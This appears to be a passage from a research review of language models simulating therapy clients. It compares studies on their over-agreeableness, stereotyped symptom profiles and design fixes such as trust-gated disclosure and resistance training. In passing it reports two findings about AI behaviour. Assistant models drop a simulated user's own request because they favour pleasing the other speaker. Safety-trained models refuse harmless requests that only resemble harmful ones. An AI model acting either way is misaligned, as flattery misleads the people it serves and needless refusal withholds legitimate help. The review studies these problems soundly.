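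Hoang and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different therapist, a version of Llama 3 8B trained on preferences that match psychotherapists' judgements, and got the same overall findings. The result therefore doesn't depend on one particular therapist model. But both therapists were language models, so they could have shared a tendency to encourage.

A rude therapist provides a stronger test of whether simulated clients are too agreeable. *PatientHub* (Sabour, Ng and Huang, 2026) paired clients with either a cooperative therapist or one who was dismissive, invalidating and lacking in empathy. Each session lasted up to 15 turns, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated whether the clients showed appropriate resistance. PATIENT-Ψ clients, played by GPT-4o, scored 2.44 out of 5 with the cooperative therapist and only 2.88 with the dismissive one. Scores for clients from another simulator, MindVoyager,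 rose from 2.44 to 2.70. The clients still gave way too easily, even though nobody was nudging them towards recovery.

CARS, which also used GPT-4o but adjusted the client's resistance at each turn, scored about 3.7 with both therapists. It was the only simulator that let the client end the session, and its clients left the dismissive therapist after an average of 5.1 turns. Real clients do walk out, so a simulator that doesn't let them makes them look more patient than they are. The researchers don't claim that the judge's ratings capture clinical realism. Even so, the small rise for PATIENT-Ψ makes it unlikely that an encouraging therapist is the whole explanation.

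### Does safety training soften despair?

Assistant training also includes safety training, which may make it harder for a model to sound hopeless. *Eeyore* (2025), which introduced a simulator of depressed clients, argues that training models to be positive, supportive and safe limits how much depression they can express, however careful the prompt. One possible reason is that models trained to refuse harmful requests often also refuse harmless ones that look similar. As *Risk and Refusal* (2026) notes, people who mention self-harm are typically expressing distress, not asking for help to do harm. A model playing a suicidal client has to write such lines itself. If it has learned to avoid the subject, it may write that things have been hard lately when the profile calls for someone who sees no reason to go on.

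The word counts in PSI-Bench give this view limited support. Human patients used 4.2 depressive words per thousand tokens, and the 14 simulated groups used between 2.1 and 4.6. Most groups were below the human rate, but several were close to it and two were slightly above. The word list is crude, as it includes "low", "close" and "jump". Simulated patients evidently can use depressive words, but their messages turn positive within a few turns.

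There is clearer evidence that models struggle with roles that conflict with their values training. *Too Good to be Bad* (Yi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested how faithfully leading models of the time, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, played 800 fictional characters, as scored by an LLM judge. The average score fell from 3.21 for moral paragons to 2.62 for villains, and most of the fall came between flawed but well-meaning characters and selfish ones. Models may have had less practice with villains, which are rare in the collection the characters came from, but selfish characters are common there. The models did worst on traits such as "manipulative" and "deceitful".

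Depressed people aren't villains, so this bears only indirectly on simulating despair. It is more relevant to clients who hide things. For example, a simulated client whose profile says he drinks a bottle of vodka a day must be able to deceive his counsellor by telling her he drinks "the odd beer".

But training after pretraining doesn't always make a model more cheerful. *Gemma Needs Help* (2026) compares the base and assistant versions of three models by having them continue partly written replies. In Google's Gemma 27B, the later training amplified expressions that resemble distress. This shows that "assistant training" covers many procedures, which can push a model's emotional tone in opposite directions. Gemma was speaking as itself, not playing a client, so the result doesn't show that it would portray despair well. No experiment described here compares the same client before and after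 safety training alone, so the effect of safety training on portrayed despair remains a reasonable suspicion.

### Training a model to be the user

PSI-Bench can't show that assistant training causes the problem, because all seven models it tested had received that training. A direct test needs a model with different training. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) trained one, UserLM-8b, from the base version of Llama 3 8B. Using 343,951 conversations between real people and ChatGPT, they trained it to predict the user's next message instead of the assistant's, given the conversation so far and a short summary of what the user wanted. A conversation with $K$ user turns produced $K+1$ training examples, and in the last one the correct response was to end the conversation.

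The researchers compared UserLM-8b with assistants prompted to play users by spreading information over several turns, avoiding wordiness and making the occasional typo. In one test, the simulated user asked a multiple-choice question, and the assistant replied that it didn't know and asked the user for the answer. Staying in role meant not supplying the answer, because someone who really wanted to know it would not do so. UserLM-8b stayed in role 94 per cent of the time, and GPT-4o only 39 per cent.

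In another test, the assistant couldn't answer the simulated user's question and suggested a different topic. Playing the user, GPT-4o kept to its original request 71 per cent of the time and UserLM-8b 95 per cent. Naous and colleagues suspect that assistant models were easily diverted because they are sycophantic and favour pleasing the other speaker over following their original instruction. A simulated client does something similar when it drops its own view of things after a counsellor offers a new one.

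| Measure (0–100) | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o | UserLM-8b | Real users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays in the user's role | 80.2 | 38.9 | 94.0 | – |
| Keeps to its own request | 88.7 | 71.0 | 94.7 | – |
| Ends the conversation where the real user did (F1) | 15.3 | 1.4 | 63.5 | – |
| AI detector's confidence that a person wrote it | 0.04 | 3.3 | 80.2 | 90.2 |
| Variety of opening messages | 66.1 | 74.4 | 94.6 | 94.0 |

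The stronger assistant was worse at both staying in role and keeping to its request, as we would expect if better assistants were worse at simulating users. However, GPT-4o's opening messages were more varied than GPT-4o mini's, which doesn't fit this pattern. The assistants almost never ended a conversation at the point where the real user had. Simulated users that cooperate too much also make the AI systems they test look more capable than they are.

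A comparison by Naous and colleagues comes closer to isolating the cause. They trained base models and models that had already been through assistant training to simulate users, using the same method for both. The models that started as base models predicted real users' words better. Assistant training therefore left the models less suited to simulating users, even after extensive retraining on real users' words.

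But skipping assistant training is not enough. Before any training on user messages, the base version of Llama 3 8B predicted users' words less well than the assistant version did. Most of UserLM-8b's advantage came from training on real users' messages. Simulating distressed clients the same way would require many transcripts of real counselling sessions, most of which are confidential. UserLM-8b was trained on people's requests to a chatbot, and its tests, which involved general questions, mathematics and programming, did not require it to sound ashamed or bereaved.

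UserLM-8b's advantage also shrinks in other settings. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play airline and retail customers in 165 tasks, then gave the same tasks to 31 simulators. The simulators were generally too cooperative. When the AI agent made a mistake, they tended to change course quietly where people would push back. On an overall index of resemblance to people, separate groups of humans scored 92.7 out of 100 when compared with each other. DeepSeek-V3.1 came closest with 76.0, GPT-4o scored 71.2, and UserLM-8b scored 62.0.

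UserLM-8b beat GPT-4o by 80.0 to 72.4 on reactions to errors, which include emotional and accusing language, but GPT-5.1, an assistant, scored 88.1. UserLM-8b trailed GPT-4o most in how it gave out information, scoring 50.8 to GPT-4o's 84.4. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on chatbot users may not transfer well to customer service, and counselling is even less like what it learned. The two studies support the claim that assistant training biases models towards cooperation, but they don't show that every assistant-trained model will be a worse simulator than a specialised one.

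### Telling an assistant to resist

If assistant training made models overwhelmingly agreeable, telling them to be difficult would have little effect. Liu and colleagues tested this by giving several models a description of the ways clients resist, then having them answer a fixed series of counsellor turns as 100 different clients. GPT-5.1 resisted in 36 per cent of its replies, close to the roughly 34 per cent that the published scores imply for clients in the reference dialogues.

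Its timing was much worse. Only 59 per cent of its resistant replies came where the reference client also resisted, and it failed to resist in 37 per cent of the places where that client did. The much smaller Qwen3-8B resisted too often, in 45 per cent of its replies, and only 37 per cent of those came where the reference client resisted. A prompt can evidently make an assistant-trained model less compliant, but the client may then balk at a harmless question and give in to a clumsy one, which would mislead a trainee about what provokes people.

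The reference dialogues are partly artificial. DeepSeek-V3.2 added client resistance to real Chinese counselling conversations, at points where the counsellor's words seemed likely to provoke it, and professional counsellors checked the labels. A real client might have resisted at other points, so some of GPT-5.1's apparent mistakes could be natural client behaviour.

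## The view that simulated clients are stereotypes, not unstable characters

Some researchers think the main fault of simulated clients is that they are stereotypes. In their view, models keep a client's character consistent enough throughout a dialogue, but the character is a poor likeness of the person in the profile. The client has every symptom people associate with the diagnosis, is more severely ill than the profile implies, and resembles every other client with that diagnosis.

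Consistency checks can't reveal a stereotype, because they compare a client only with itself. Suppose the real man behind Dennis sleeps and eats well and is tormented only by the car park. A model that made him sleepless, without appetite and unable to concentrate in every session would be consistent but wrong about him. A stereotype may be easier to maintain than an individual, since each symptom follows from the diagnosis and there are no exceptions to remember.

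If a course uses one profile fifty times, the students should meet much the same client, which is the point of a standardised patient. Sameness is a fault when different profiles produce the same client, or when a short description that fits thousands of people always produces the same one.

### Five women with eating disorders

*Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs* (Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues, 2026) tested models against five published case reports. Each report described a woman and gave her score on the EDE-Q, a standard eating-disorder questionnaire scored from 0 to 6 overall. The researchers wrote profiles from the reports but left the scores out. Six models then played the women: Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT 5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Flash, gpt-oss-120b and Llama 3.3 70B.

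In each run, the model described three situations in character: a week's eating, a Friday night with pizza and leftover cake in the fridge, and a corporate lunch. It then filled in the questionnaire as the woman. The researchers usually repeated this 50 times for each profile. Claude, GPT 5.4 and Gemini also served as outside raters, predicting the woman's questionnaire answers from the stories alone.

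The scores barely changed between runs, but they were mostly too high. For five of the models, the standard deviation averaged 2 to 4 per cent of the mean, and for gpt-oss-120b it was 7.7 per cent. In 30 per cent of the combinations of question, model and profile, every run gave the same answer.

| Case | Published score | Average scores of the six models |
|---|---|---|
| Bulimia | 5.25 | 4.91–5.68 |
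| Bulimia after anorexia | 4.30 | 4.86–5.97 |
| Binge eating and night eating | 3.60 | 4.52–5.76 |
| Binge eating | 3.49 | 3.98–5.39 |
| Purging disorder | 2.64 | 4.08–5.37 |

Averaged over the five cases, the models overshot by 0.7 points (gpt-oss-120b) to 1.8 points (Gemini). The more serious problem is that the models made the women too alike. The women's published scores span 2.6 points, but the models' pooled averages span less than 0.6. Four of the six models also made the second woman in the table more ill than the first, reversing the order of their published scores.

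The models handled the questionnaire's four parts differently. Scores for restraint, which covers dieting and food rules, ranged from 3.4 for the woman with binge eating to 5.4 for the one with a history of anorexia. Average scores for concern about body shape and concern about weight were both above 5 for all five women. Haase and colleagues call this "selective stereotyping". The models reflected each woman's eating habits but portrayed all of them as almost maximally unhappy with their bodies.

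### The missing middle

The models came within 0.43 points of the published score for the most severe case. They could also play someone who wasn't ill. When the researchers asked four of them to be a healthy 25-year-old who enjoys cooking and is comfortable with her body, the scores fell to between 0 and 0.27. But they couldn't play someone moderately ill, a gap Haase and colleagues call the "missing middle". The gap didn't close over nine exchanges with a neutral interviewer. The scores of four out of five models rose slightly, moving further from the published ones.

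Richer profiles hardly helped either. The researchers wrote three versions of each profile. The fullest included the woman's family, past traumas and relationships. The second kept only what maintains the disorder, such as food rules and the moods that set off a binge. The shortest gave little more than a diagnosis, age, body mass index and how often she binged or purged. The choice of version explained 1 per cent of the variation in overall scores, compared with 14 per cent for the choice of woman and 49 per cent for the choice of model.

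A likely reason is that a biography adds facts without indicating how strongly the person feels. The full profile for purging disorder mentions a breakup, close friends, and a father who stayed in Costa Rica. It describes the client as dissatisfied with her body and afraid of gaining weight, which the questionnaire covers more than any other topic, but it doesn't indicate how severe these feelings are. The model has to fill in the severity, and the diagnosis is the best information it has for doing so.

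An earlier experiment by an overlapping team supports this explanation. In *Stable Personas*, Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026) had seven models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, play people with low, moderate or high levels of ADHD. These profiles did state the degree, either in words for how often each trait appeared or as ratings out of 7. On a self-report scale from 0 to 36, the low, moderate and high personas averaged 1.2, 18.5 and 29.0, so the moderate ones scored very close to the midpoint. Turning "sometimes" into a middling number requires little acting, but the result does suggest that models fail to portray moderate levels mainly when they have to infer them.

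The published scores are also an imperfect standard, because each comes from one occasion and people's answers vary somewhat over time. The woman with purging disorder had the lowest EDE-Q score, but she made herself vomit almost daily. She scored 31 out of 48 on a separate measure of how much the disorder impaired her life, the same as the woman with the highest EDE-Q score. Claude, GPT 5.4 and Gemini all came within two points of her impairment score. An actor who read her profile might also have guessed that she was unhappier with her body than she reported. Haase and colleagues didn't have people play the same cases, so they can't tell how much of the overshoot is specific to models.

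### Playing the average patient

*The Average Patient* hypothesizes that both the exaggeration and the sameness arise because a model told only a condition and its severity answers each question at the level typical of that condition and severity. Each answer is then reasonable by itself, but real patients are rarely typical in everything.

The PHQ-9, a common depression questionnaire, lists nine symptoms, each scored from 0 ("not at all") to 3 ("nearly every day"). A group of people could all score 15 because each has five symptoms nearly every day and none of the other four. If the five differ from person to person, the group's average for each symptom may be between 1 and 2. A model playing the average patient would therefore report all nine symptoms at a middling level, although nobody in the group has that pattern.

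The researchers also worked out a limit on how much simulated patients can differ, which they call an information budget:

$$H(\hat{X}) \le H(\Pi) + \sum_{k} H(\hat{X}_k \mid \Pi)$$

$H$ is entropy, a measure of unpredictability in bits, where a fair coin toss has one bit. The left side is the variety among the completed questionnaires. On the right, $H(\Pi)$ is the variety among the profiles, and the sum adds the unpredictability left in the answer to each question $k$ once the profile is fixed. Simulated patients can therefore differ only because their profiles differ or because the model's answers are partly random.

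Both sources can be small. A profile that names one of four severities contributes at most 2 bits. The randomness of a single PHQ-9 answer averaged 0.29 to 0.73 bits, depending on the model, compared with 1.15 to 1.51 bits among real people with the same total scores. At those averages, one profile can produce the equivalent of at most 6 to 97 equally likely sets of answers, while the same calculation for real people gives about 1,300 to 12,500.

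The budget is an upper limit that models may not reach. The researchers gave the models 400 client descriptions from the CACTUS counselling dataset, which contained enough information for every client to answer differently. Only 43 to 68 per cent of the resulting PHQ-9 answer patterns were distinct, compared with 97 to 98 per cent among real people with the same total scores.

Making the answers more random wouldn't solve this. When the researchers added enough noise to match the variety among real people, the combinations of symptoms became even less realistic. Among real people with the same total, for instance, those who sleep badly also tend to be tired, and random changes to the answers destroy such patterns.

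### Seventeen models and real people with the same scores

To test the hypothesis, the researchers compared each simulated answer sheet with those of real people who had the same total score. Without this step, two patients might look different only because one was more ill. The simulated patients varied 1.5 to 11 times less than the real people and reported far more symptoms.

| PHQ-9 answers, total scores of 15–24 | Real people | Simulated patients, by model |
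|---|---|---|
| Answers of "not at all" | 10–15% | 0–4.5% |
| Patients with all eight symptoms other than suicidal thoughts | 47–60% | 99–100% |
| Patients with thoughts of death or self-harm | 43% | 60–100% |

The last row is some evidence against the suspicion that safety training stops models from portraying despair, since these models reported suicidal thoughts too often. They also reported them in speech. When an interviewer asked directly, at least 95 per cent of simulated patients with moderate or worse depression said they had thought they would be better off dead. The models clearly weren't avoiding the subject, though admitting to such thoughts is easier than conveying hopelessness over a whole session.

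The totals were too high as well. Models playing mild, moderate and moderately severe depression had median scores of 12, 17 and 21, above the upper limits of those bands, which are 9, 14 and 19. Some of this may be a misunderstanding, because clinicians often use "mild depression" to mean a score of 10 or more. But when the profile described the person only as mildly affected in daily life, at least 94 per cent of the scores from GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 were still above the mild band.

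A stereotype also leaves out symptoms that real people report. On a questionnaire about bodily symptoms, the simulated patients reported fainting 21 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent for real people with the same total scores, presumably because fainting is not part of the usual picture of the condition.

Keough (2026), in *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations*, found the opposite gap when the profiles named no illness. GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-3-Flash, DeepSeek-V3 and GLM-4.7 answered an eight-question version of the PHQ as Americans described only by race, gender, income and relationship status. In every group Keough could check against national survey data, the models' average score was 2.8 to 5.5 points too high on a 24-point scale. More than half of the scores for people who weren't transgender fell between 5 and 9, compared with 15 per cent of real adults' scores. None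 of those 14,400 simulated scores reached 20, although about one real adult in 170 scores that high.

Here the extremes were missing, along with most of the people who have hardly any symptoms. The average-patient hypothesis fits both results. If models' answers cluster around whatever seems typical of the person described, they will fall near the top of the scale for someone with an eating-disorder diagnosis and indicate mild symptoms for an ordinary person taking a depression test. Keough's instructions encouraged this by telling the models to answer according to the statistical likelihood of symptoms in the group. Keough also warns that repeated answers to one prompt don't represent distinct people, so the study can't measure how much variety is lost.

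In Keough's results, two answers to an identical prompt fell into different severity categories about a third of the time. This seems to contradict the idea that simulated patients are too stable, but the two answers differed by less than 2 points on average. Many scores lay close to the boundary at 10, where a small change can move a patient from "mild" to "moderate", so a simulated patient can change category between runs even when the scores as a whole are bunched too closely together.

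### People who fake an injury

Human role-players imitate distress too, so they might fall into the same stereotypes. *The Average Patient* checks this with data from an earlier study of university students. Of these, 69 had suffered a physical or psychological injury. The experimenters asked another 39, who were uninjured, to imagine faking an injury to reduce their tuition fees. Both groups rated themselves on 20 post-traumatic symptoms.

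The fakers, who had no training as actors, answered "not at all" 0.90 times as often as injured students with the same total scores, perhaps because someone faking an injury still draws on a life in which many things are fine. The highest ratio for any model playing an injured student was 0.37. When the researchers also asked the models to fake an injury, 15 of the 17 raised their scores further and gave more extreme answers, while the human fakers did neither.

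This is one small study, and faking answers on a form is easier than keeping up a part in conversation. A classifier that could tell most of the models from the injured students could not do the same for the fakers, but there were too few injured students for a strong test. Still, the result weakens the defence that an actor would be as stereotyped as a model, because it suggests that people imitate illness more individually than models do, at least on a form.

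### Filling in a form and talking in character

Most of this evidence comes from questionnaires, but trainee counsellors practise through conversation. A model playing a depressed client might report every symptom on a questionnaire and still spend the session talking about his boiler. The questionnaire would then misrepresent the client the trainee meets.

Models' self-reports can differ from judges' ratings of what they say. When Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues gave the models no persona, they averaged 14.7 out of 36 on the ADHD self-report, but LLM judges that read their accounts of a working day gave them only 2.2. In conversations of 18 turns, the self-reports of models playing people with high ADHD stayed at about 28, while the judges' ratings of what they said fell from 17.5 to 14.0. A model fills in the self-report with the profile still in its input, so a steady score may show only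 that it can still read the profile.

Haase and colleagues answer the objection with scores from outside raters, who saw only the stories. These scores averaged 5.15, almost the same as the 5.20 from self-reports. The researchers conclude that the exaggeration was already in what the simulated patients said. That may be right, but the raters were language models too, and their ratings often disagreed. They also had to infer from stories about food how each woman felt about her weight. If they shared the stereotype, they would have exaggerated in the same way.

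The interviews in *The Average Patient* are better evidence. Seven models played patients and answered nine scripted questions, one for each PHQ-9 symptom, and other models rated the transcripts. When the patient's profile gave only a severity, the raters found all eight symptoms other than suicidal thoughts in at least 97.5 per cent of each model's interviews. The figure for real people with the same PHQ-9 totals was between 49 and 85 per cent. Five graduate students then rated 64 of the transcripts without seeing the profiles. They also found all eight symptoms in all 14 of the severity-only interviews, so the result doesn't depend on an LLM judge.

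The stereotyping also occurs with longer profiles. The TalkDep personas run to several hundred words, and their designers wrote them with clinical psychologists. Among those with moderate or worse depression, 81 to 100 per cent of personas had all eight symptoms, compared with 45 to 80 per cent of real people.

But an interviewer who asks about each symptom in turn is more or less reading a questionnaire aloud, so the interviews can't show whether clients would be as alike if they chose the topics themselves. PSI-Bench measured freer conversations and found that simulated patients differed much less in vocabulary than human ones. The objection is therefore a good reason to distrust the exact figures for lost variety, but a weaker reason to doubt that variety is lost.

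### What real symptom profiles repair

Nobody has yet shown where the stereotypes come from. Haase and colleagues attribute them to pretraining because adding detail to the profile changed so little. But they tested no base models, so assistant training could be responsible, and SimBench found that such training makes models worse at reproducing disagreement among people. If so, the stereotypes and the instability may have a common cause. The same client can certainly show both problems, for example by starting with every textbook symptom and feeling much better four turns later.

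Whatever the cause, designers can try to put the missing variety into the prompt. *The Average Patient* tested several ways to do this on seven models. The table shows how much simulated patients differed from one another on the PHQ-9, as a percentage of how much real people with the same total scores differed.

| Profile or instruction | Variety, median of seven models |
|---|---|
| One line naming the severity | 16% |
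| The same, with an invented biography | 23% |
| The same, with a reminder that patients differ | 29% |
| CACTUS client descriptions | 39% |
| TalkDep personas | 41% |
| Five real people's answer sheets as examples | 48% |

The biography again made little difference, while examples of real symptoms helped most. Larger models were not reliably more varied. The researchers compared 52 configurations, and none exceeded 57 per cent.

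Specifying the symptoms was the most effective repair. For another set of interviews, the researchers gave each simulated patient, as private background, a real person's answers to an American health survey about nine symptoms and how often they occurred. The model then had to put these into words. This restored half to two thirds of the variety in the original answers. It also produced patients who lacked some symptoms, as real ones do. This made it possible to test whether an AI interviewer recognised an absent symptom, which was impossible with patients who had them all.

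Part of the remaining loss came from exaggeration. When the profile said that a symptom occurred on "several days", the graduate students rated it as more frequent in 75 per cent of cases. They were often unsure about these ratings, and the LLM judge overrated the same symptoms even more often. But a model seems able to exaggerate a symptom even when its profile states exactly how mild it is.

Designers can also base a persona on a real person instead of a list of symptoms. *Developing Virtual Personas from User-Level Social Media Data* (2026) describes personas built from the posting histories of Italian Reddit users who had written about depression or anxiety. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V4-Pro filled in questionnaires as these people. In the best condition, DeepSeek's PHQ-9 totals correlated at 0.98 with a psychologist's ratings, although the answers to some individual questions were much less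 stable than the totals. The correlation would be the same if every persona scored five points too high, so it doesn't rule out exaggeration. It does show that the personas were in nearly the right order of severity, which the five women with eating disorders were not.

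## The view that better design can fix the faults

Giving a model a real person's symptoms makes simulated clients less alike, but it doesn't stop a client from reciting them all in the first reply. Many designers think they can fix that too. They accept that a chat model with a profile and an instruction to act as a client will usually be too open and recover too fast, and they blame the set-up. Some build software around the model to control what it knows and how it reacts at each turn. Others retrain the model on conversations with less obliging clients. (Designers can also reward consistency during reinforcement learning, or adjust a model's internal activity while it writes.)

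### Keeping the secret out of the prompt

Most simulators put the client's whole profile, including secrets, in the prompt and tell the model to reveal it gradually. PatientAct, published by Sabour and colleagues in August 2026, instead withholds each sensitive memory from the model until the simulated client trusts the counsellor enough to share it.

PatientAct's profiles use a format that clinicians call the 5Ps to explain why a client suffers as well as how. For Dennis, the presenting problem might be his lonely evenings, and the precipitating factor is Maureen's death. A predisposing factor could be a childhood in which nobody discussed feelings. The perpetuating factor is a cycle in which changing the subject brings relief, so nobody hears about his guilt and it never eases. Old friends from the bus depot might be a protective factor. The profile also records his beliefs, how he copes,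 and what he wants and expects from the counsellor.

The model always receives the basic facts and the client's current concern. GPT-5.4 divides most of the remaining information into separate items and tags each with a few topics that make it relevant. It also gives each item a required level of trust, which is low for poor sleep and high for a childhood rejection. It flags items that would make the client uncomfortable if the counsellor approached them too early.

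Trust starts at 2.5 on a scale from 1 to 4, whose seven levels come from a study of 212 real counselling sessions. After each exchange, the model judges whether trust has changed slightly (by 0.25) or significantly (by 0.5). An ordinary sympathetic reply doesn't change it. Trust can rise when the counsellor correctly names something the client hasn't said, or lets a change of subject pass. It falls when she pushes for more or offers a new interpretation too soon.

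Suppose Dennis will share his memory of the car park only once his trust level reaches 3.5. If he starts at 2.5 and each slight gain adds 0.25, that takes four gains. But if the counsellor presses him after the third, his trust may drop by 0.5, from 3.25 to 2.75, and she then needs three more gains instead of one. Since most exchanges don't change his trust, she could easily reach the end of the session without hearing about the car park.

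The counsellor also has to raise a relevant topic. If she asks about the day Maureen died while trust is still at 2.5, the software withholds the memory from the model and indicates only that the topic is sensitive. Dennis talks about the boiler instead. If she lets him, his trust may rise, so his resistance gives her a chance to work towards the disclosure.

*Evaluation of Motivational Interviewing Counsellors with Task-Aware Multi-Stage LLM-Based Simulated Clients* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses stricter rules. In its simulator, Evoke-Sim, GPT-5.2 plays smokers, using 83 profiles drawn from real smokers' conversations with a chatbot counsellor. The software releases at most one new reason for quitting or obstacle to quitting per turn, and only if the counsellor asks about that kind of information. If the counsellor asks about three or more kinds at once, the software releases nothing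 new. It hides the client's possible next steps until the last of three stages, and the client ends the session if the counsellor keeps asking for them too early.

Hiding information also creates a risk, because if the prompt leaves out how Maureen died, the model may make something up, and Dennis will contradict himself once the real memory unlocks. The evidence so far suggests this is uncommon in short sessions. Zhu and colleagues found that Evoke-Sim made fewer statements unsupported by the profile than a client with the whole profile in its prompt. Human raters also scored PatientAct's clients higher for consistency when memories were locked (4.37 out of 5) than when everything was in the prompt (3.83).

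### Disclosure rules from real therapy

In PatientAct, a model sets how much trust each memory requires. *Empirically Grounded Behavioral Adaptivity for LLM-Based Virtual Patients in Psychotherapy Training* introduced the Adaptive Virtual Patient in June 2026. Part of that system's rule comes from a statistical model, fitted to transcripts of nearly 2,000 hours of therapy, that estimates how a therapist's empathy and exploration affect what the client discloses next.

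GPT-4o-mini scores each of the trainee's messages from 0 to 2 on four skills. Three are forms of empathy: interpretation ($i$) shows an understanding of the client's experience, emotional reaction ($e$) expresses warmth or concern, and reflection ($r$) restates or deepens what the client said. The fourth, exploration ($x$), invites the client to say more. The software adds the scores up over the session:

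$$D_t = 0.2\sum_{\tau \le t}\left(0.15 + i_\tau + e_\tau + r_\tau + 3x_\tau + \varepsilon_\tau\right)$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is a little random noise. The client is guarded while $D$ is below 4.5, shares specific personal matters once it reaches 4.5, and reveals the most sensitive material once it reaches 10. The model receives only the topics allowed at the current level. At first Sam, a guarded teacher, can say little more than that work is stressful. Later she can mention fights with her girlfriend, and at the highest level she can talk about her thoughts of suicide.

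A message that combines a strong open question ($x=2$) with a simple reflection ($r=1$) adds 1.43 points. Four such messages bring Sam to the middle level and seven to the highest. A very warm message with no question ($e=2$) adds only 0.43, so a trainee who sent only these would need eleven to reach the middle level.

This rule is based less on the transcripts than the description suggests. In the transcripts, empathy and exploration had roughly equal effects, so each of the three empathy skills counts once and exploration counts three times. The designers chose the thresholds and the 0.2 multiplier themselves, to suit the length of a practice session.

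The rule also rewards some poor counselling. A generic question such as "What happened?" scores 1 for exploration and adds 0.63 points. A trainee who asked it eight times would reach the middle level, and one who asked it sixteen times would bring out the suicidal thoughts, without showing any empathy. The researchers acknowledge that repeating one skill can keep advancing disclosure. The score also never goes down, so a trainee who earned Sam's trust and then mocked her would lose no points. PatientAct handles this better because trust can fall.

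### The kinds of resistance

If a simulated client withholds a fact, the designer must still decide how the client will avoid talking about it. Clinicians distinguish several forms of resistance, and PatientAct uses seven from a 1989 classification. A client may say very little, talk about something irrelevant, discuss things only superficially, or analyse feelings in the abstract to avoid having them. Clients may also be hostile, become defensive, or agree with everything without engaging.

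Before each reply, PatientAct chooses how the client will respond. It first picks one of seven reactions to the counsellor's message, such as "understood", "challenged" or "scared", with a low, moderate or high intensity. It then picks one of eight behaviours, including telling a story, exploring a feeling and resisting. If it picks resisting, it also chooses a form of resistance that suits the client's habits. The software attaches these choices to the counsellor's message as a hidden note, and the model writes the client's reply.

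If the counsellor asks Dennis what he felt at the hospital, for example, the note might specify strong fear and irrelevant talk, and Dennis would bring up the boiler. A client who felt misunderstood might answer the same question with "I don't see what that's got to do with anything."

For ResistClient, published in April 2026, Liu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-8B, to choose the reaction instead of using such software. They classify resistance into five kinds, each with typical triggers. The lines for Dennis here are invented.

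| Kind | What tends to provoke it | How Dennis might sound |
|---|---|---|
| Controlling | Direct advice, or the counsellor setting the agenda | "No, I want to sort the pension out first." |
| Emotional | Pressing on strong feelings before the client feels safe | "What do you want, me in bits?" |
| Defensive | Discussion of the counsellor's methods or competence | "And they train you to ask that, do they?" |
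| Avoidant | Questions about the central conflict or personal responsibility | "Did I say the boiler man's coming Thursday?" |
| Compliant | Open invitations to go deeper | "Yes, I expect you're right." |

Compliant resistance was the most common kind in the training data, with 1,277 instances against 116 of controlling resistance. Liu and colleagues attribute this partly to Chinese norms of politeness and harmony, so the proportions may be wrong for other countries. Compliant resistance is also the hardest kind to tell from genuine agreement. "Yes, I expect you're right" could come from a resistant widower or from an over-compliant simulation, and only his later behaviour will show which. The model that labelled the data often confused compliant resistance with genuine agreement at first. After the researchers tightened the definition and improved the examples, its agreement with counsellors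 rose from a kappa of 0.58 to 0.72.

### Retraining the model

Liu and colleagues trained ResistClient in two stages. In the first, they trained Qwen3-8B on 1,849 Chinese counselling conversations to produce the client's reply, the type of reaction and the reason for it. DeepSeek-V3.2 had rewritten most of these conversations to add resistance. DeepSeek changed only a client's reply and up to three later turns, with no more than one main episode of resistance per session.

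The second stage taught the model to reason about the client's motives. It had to relate the profile to possible resistance, infer the client's current state from the conversation, choose a reaction, and then write the reply. Four counsellors scored each step from 0 to 5 and scored whether the reply matched the chosen reaction. Reinforcement learning then made highly scored reasoning and replies more likely.

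Each stage improved the model's timing when it answered the same fixed series of counsellor turns as GPT-5.1.

| Model | F1 score for resisting in the right places |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 42 |
| GPT-5.1, with a description of resistance | 61 |
| Qwen3-8B after the first stage | 68 |
| ResistClient, after both stages | 74 |

Most of the gain came from the rewritten dialogues, and a smaller part came from the reasoning. But the test conversations came from the same rewritten collection as the training data. ResistClient had learned where DeepSeek-V3.2 tends to place resistance, while GPT-5.1 was given only a description.

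Counsellors also talked with the simulators and rated ResistClient's realism at 2.39 out of 3, against 2.01 for the next-best simulator. ResistClient scored slightly lower than that simulator on consistency with the profile (1.75 against 1.83). The same four counsellors had checked the training data and scored the model's reasoning, so their ratings may partly reflect how well it had learned their preferences.

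*When Clients Stop Following* (2026) objects instead that ResistClient focuses on the client and allows too little interaction with the counsellor. The paper introduced CARS, the simulator whose clients could walk out on a dismissive therapist. It treats resistance as a process that depends on the client's beliefs and changes with what the counsellor does.

*Eeyore* (2025) describes a model trained on what real people wrote or said, without added resistance. Its designers collected 3,042 depression-related conversations from Reddit threads, transcripts of counselling videos, motivational interviewing sessions and chats between crowdworkers. They used GPT-4o to extract a profile of the distressed person from each conversation. Six experts checked a sample and judged 85 per cent of the extracted traits accurate, although more than half of these were reasonable inferences rather than things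 the person had said. The designers then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to write the distressed person's side of each conversation from the profile.

After this training, the model's replies fitted 96 per cent of the profile's attributes on average, but only 32 per cent of replies fitted all of them. To correct the remaining errors, the designers used preference training, which makes a model more likely to produce the better of two replies. To get a clearly worse reply for each pair, they altered 30 per cent of the profile, for example by changing a severe symptom to a mild one, and had the model answer as that slightly different client. They kept 1,933 pairs, then added 250 choices by mental health professionals and senior students who had chatted with the model.

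Fifteen counsellors and senior psychology students compared Eeyore with PATIENT-Ψ and Roleplay-doh, which both used GPT-4o. Eeyore had the highest average score on all five questions, which covered depressive language, patterns of thought, subtle emotion, fidelity to the profile and avoidance of AI-like replies. Some of the differences were not statistically significant. Its lead was largest for subtle emotion and avoidance of AI-like replies.

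A small model with suitable training can therefore seem more authentic than a much larger assistant, though this result comes from only 15 experts and a comparison with a 2024 model. *Eeyore* doesn't show which part of the training helped, because its designers never tested the parts separately. They say that human ratings were too costly for this and that automatic ratings weren't sensitive enough. For instance, an automated interviewer gave the three simulators 4.29, 4.28 and 4.22 out of 5 for portraying the right severity of symptoms.

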